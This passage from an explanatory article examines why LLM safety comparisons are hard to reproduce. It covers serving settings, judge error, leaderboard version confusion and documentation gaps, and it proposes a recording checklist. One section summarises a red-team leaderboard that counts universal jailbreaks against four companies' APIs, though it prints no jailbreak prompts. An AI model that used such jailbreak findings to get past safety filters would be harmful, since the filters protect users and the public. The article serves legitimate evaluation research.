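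The paper says it queried every model with greedy decoding. That is doubtful for Claude Sonnet 5, which ignores the temperature setting. Its answers may have been sampled randomly, while other models chose the most likely token at each step. This would probably matter little for an average over hundreds of prompts, but someone repeating the study would expect more stable answers than Claude Sonnet 5 gives.

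The "deflected" label can help detect serving faults. A missing assistant marker or similar formatting error would have caused the open-weight models to produce many off-target replies, even in English. The six models' English deflection rates were between 1.9% and 9.1%, so a serious template fault at Together AI is unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest English rate, 21.9%, and poor comprehension of English is very unlikely to be the reason. If a filter blocked some of its answers or returned them empty, the judge might have labelled those as deflections too. A reader would need the stop reasons and raw outputs to check whether this happened.

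The judge is a larger source of error in this study than serving. On a sample of 1,500 responses in six African languages, it agreed with the majority of three native speakers only 65.1% of the time, ranging from 57.0% in Amharic to 79.8% in Swahili. The judge is itself a served model, so it can change or be withdrawn. OpenAI is due to shut down its GPT-4.1 snapshots in January 2027, and anyone who repeats the study after that will also need a different judge.

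xAI deprecated Grok 3 and Grok 4 during the study, so Akinode and colleagues could report only the results they already had for these models. For the same reason, their overall comparison covers six African languages instead of seven.

Small test sets create a similar problem when a paper ranks models on one kind of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies. Overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, so serving variation of a few points could not reverse the order of the highest and lowest scorers. Within one policy, however, a single answer changes a model's score by 4 points, so one borderline response can change the ranking. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool the paper introduces.

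### Comparisons that include the filters on purpose

An operator's filters bias a comparison only if the researchers want to measure the model alone. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI deliberately tested whole services in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by an expert against the APIs of four companies. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

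| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Ordinary serving variation could not plausibly turn 385 successes into none. The order of Gemini and Grok is somewhat less certain. A jailbreak counts only if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests, so a small shift in a model's behaviour could move many jailbreaks across that threshold at once. The jailbreaks also share components, so they are less independent than 1,000 separate tests.

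Timm and colleagues documented their settings well. They report testing in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, and give the reasoning level for every model and the output limits, which ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens. The 8,192-token limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses.

In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning and the other two models at high. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, which would have put the two best performers at a disadvantage. Latif and colleagues found the opposite in small Qwen3 models, which gave more unsafe answers with thinking on. But FAR.AI also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 near their highest reasoning levels and found no universal jailbreaks in either, so the medium setting is unlikely to explain the zeros.

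The leaderboard can't show that Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models to refuse more reliably, because the scoring does not distinguish between a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model. A result can also become outdated without any change to the weights. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but a company can add or loosen a classifier between releases.

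### Llama 4 Maverick and its leaderboard version

Sometimes no one else can access the tested version. When Meta released the open weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That score ranked second, but Meta had earned it with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the released weights. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer and then added the released version, which ranked about 32nd.

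Nobody could have reproduced the original ranking from the downloaded files, even with the right engine and template. A careful reader could have noticed the difference from the leaderboard entry's full name, `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, while the short name "Llama 4 Maverick" covered both versions. The votes measured which answers people preferred, not safety, but a safety study could go wrong in the same way if it used a developer's early-access endpoint and reported the result under the public model's name.

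### What papers say they ran

*The Silent Hyperparameter* includes a survey of how well researchers document their software. The survey started with more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. A language model identified 9,018 papers whose authors ran open-weight text models themselves, and the researchers checked samples of its work by hand.

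| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code or project link | 6,761 of 9,018 (75%) |
| GitHub repository that lists the required software | 3,860 of 9,018 (43%) |
| No code, but the inference engine named in the text | 820 of 2,257 (36%) |

Another 460 papers linked to a GitHub repository that was empty, had been deleted or contained only documentation. Of these, 39% named the engine in the text. The abstract's conclusion that researchers "rarely" report their inference software is a little strong for figures of 36% to 43%, but most of these papers clearly don't give enough information to rebuild the original set-up. Even a list of required software may leave out the version numbers.

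The survey covers only people who ran the model themselves, so they could have reported everything. People who use a hosted endpoint often can't, because the provider doesn't tell them which engine or precision it uses. Old software can also become hard to run. The researchers found 200 inference engines in use or on offer in January 2026, and developers had not updated 44 of them for at least six months.

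Attempts to reproduce published work with commercial models have gone badly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) examined 86 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Only 18 both used OpenAI models and provided research materials, and only five of those were fit to repeat. Two of the five reproduced in part and none reproduced fully. Because 13 of the 18 could not be repeated at all, this is stronger evidence of poor documentation than of changing models. The papers were also all about software engineering, and results for safety research may differ.

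### When rankings hold

Most published rankings could still be right despite poor documentation. *The Silent Hyperparameter* checked whether its five models kept the same order when the engine changed. The order matched the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of five engines and four benchmarks.

The exception was the set of 198 science questions, on which the two models scored similarly. On the reference engine, Qwen3 4B answered 71 correctly and the DeepSeek model 66. On LMDeploy, Qwen3 4B answered 70 correctly and the DeepSeek model 71, so a six-question change in the gap reversed their order.

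Most of the other gaps were much larger, as the paper points out, so the 19 stable rankings are weak evidence that rankings hold when scores are close. Reversals would probably be more common among leading models, which often differ by a point or two on a benchmark. None of the 20 combinations involved a safety test.

Researchers can also favour a model through their choice of engine. Each of four implementations had the best average rank for at least one of the five models, so someone could raise a particular model's score by trying several and reporting the most flattering result. The paper found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose. It recommends choosing the engine before seeing any results.

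*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* also found evidence of stability, as refusal behaviour across its 21 open-weight models varied less within families than between them. The researchers ran every model locally with the transformers library, greedy decoding and the model's own template where one existed, so differences between providers can't explain the result. But the statistical test compared only a few generations each of the Llama and Qwen families, and neither result was significant (p = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

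This seems to conflict with the robot study, in which family explained almost nothing once size and release date were known. Both findings rest on few families, and the two studies used different tests. "Family" can also refer to either a model's ancestry or its developer. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, yet it complied with 29.71% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 0.16% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the difference is so large and both models ran on the same engine, DeepSeek's further training is a far more likely cause than anything about serving.

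### What a comparison should record and do

The table lists what a paper should record for each model and the fault that each item can expose.

| Record | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Requested name, version name in each response, and file revision for open weights | An alias or redirect that leads to another model |
| Provider of each request, with any gateway's routing rules | One score that mixes several hosts |
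| Precision of the weights and of the key-value cache | Compression that weakens refusals |
| Inference engine, version and launch options | Hidden defaults, such as a repetition penalty |
| Template revision and, where possible, the exact text the model received | A missing marker or an outdated template |
| System prompt, including any default one | Instructions that make a model more or less willing to refuse |
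| Sampling settings, reasoning level and output limit | Settings that the endpoint ignores, and answers cut off early |
| Date and time of each request | Faults and updates that affect only part of the data |
| Stop reasons, blocks and fallbacks | A classifier's or another model's behaviour credited to the tested model |
| Raw outputs, with the judge's version | Lost tool calls, and grading that nobody can repeat |

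Users of a hosted endpoint can't fill in every row and should write "unknown" where the provider gives no answer. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends that researchers describe results as time-dependent when they can't fix the route or the version. Saving the whole API response covers several rows without extra work.

Records help explain a discrepancy afterwards, but careful test design can prevent one. If researchers test one family in June and the other in July, any change at a provider in between will look like a difference between the families. Alternating requests between the two families avoids this. Running part of the test twice on the same endpoint shows how much the score varies between identical runs. Including harmless requests shows whether a model that refuses more is also better at recognising harm.

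An outside tester usually can't remove the filters from a closed service, but can run the open-weight model with and without a publicly available filter. If the closed service looks safer than the open-weight model without the filter but not with it, the closed service's advantage may come from its own filter.

Researchers should repeat at least a sample of the prompts at a second provider. For an open-weight model, this can be another host or a local copy. For many closed models, it can be a cloud platform such as Bedrock or Vertex AI. Two providers are too few to estimate serving variation precisely, but comparing them can reveal a broken endpoint. If model A's attack success rate is 6% at one host and 14% at another, the researchers should find out why before claiming that A is safer than a model that scored 12%.
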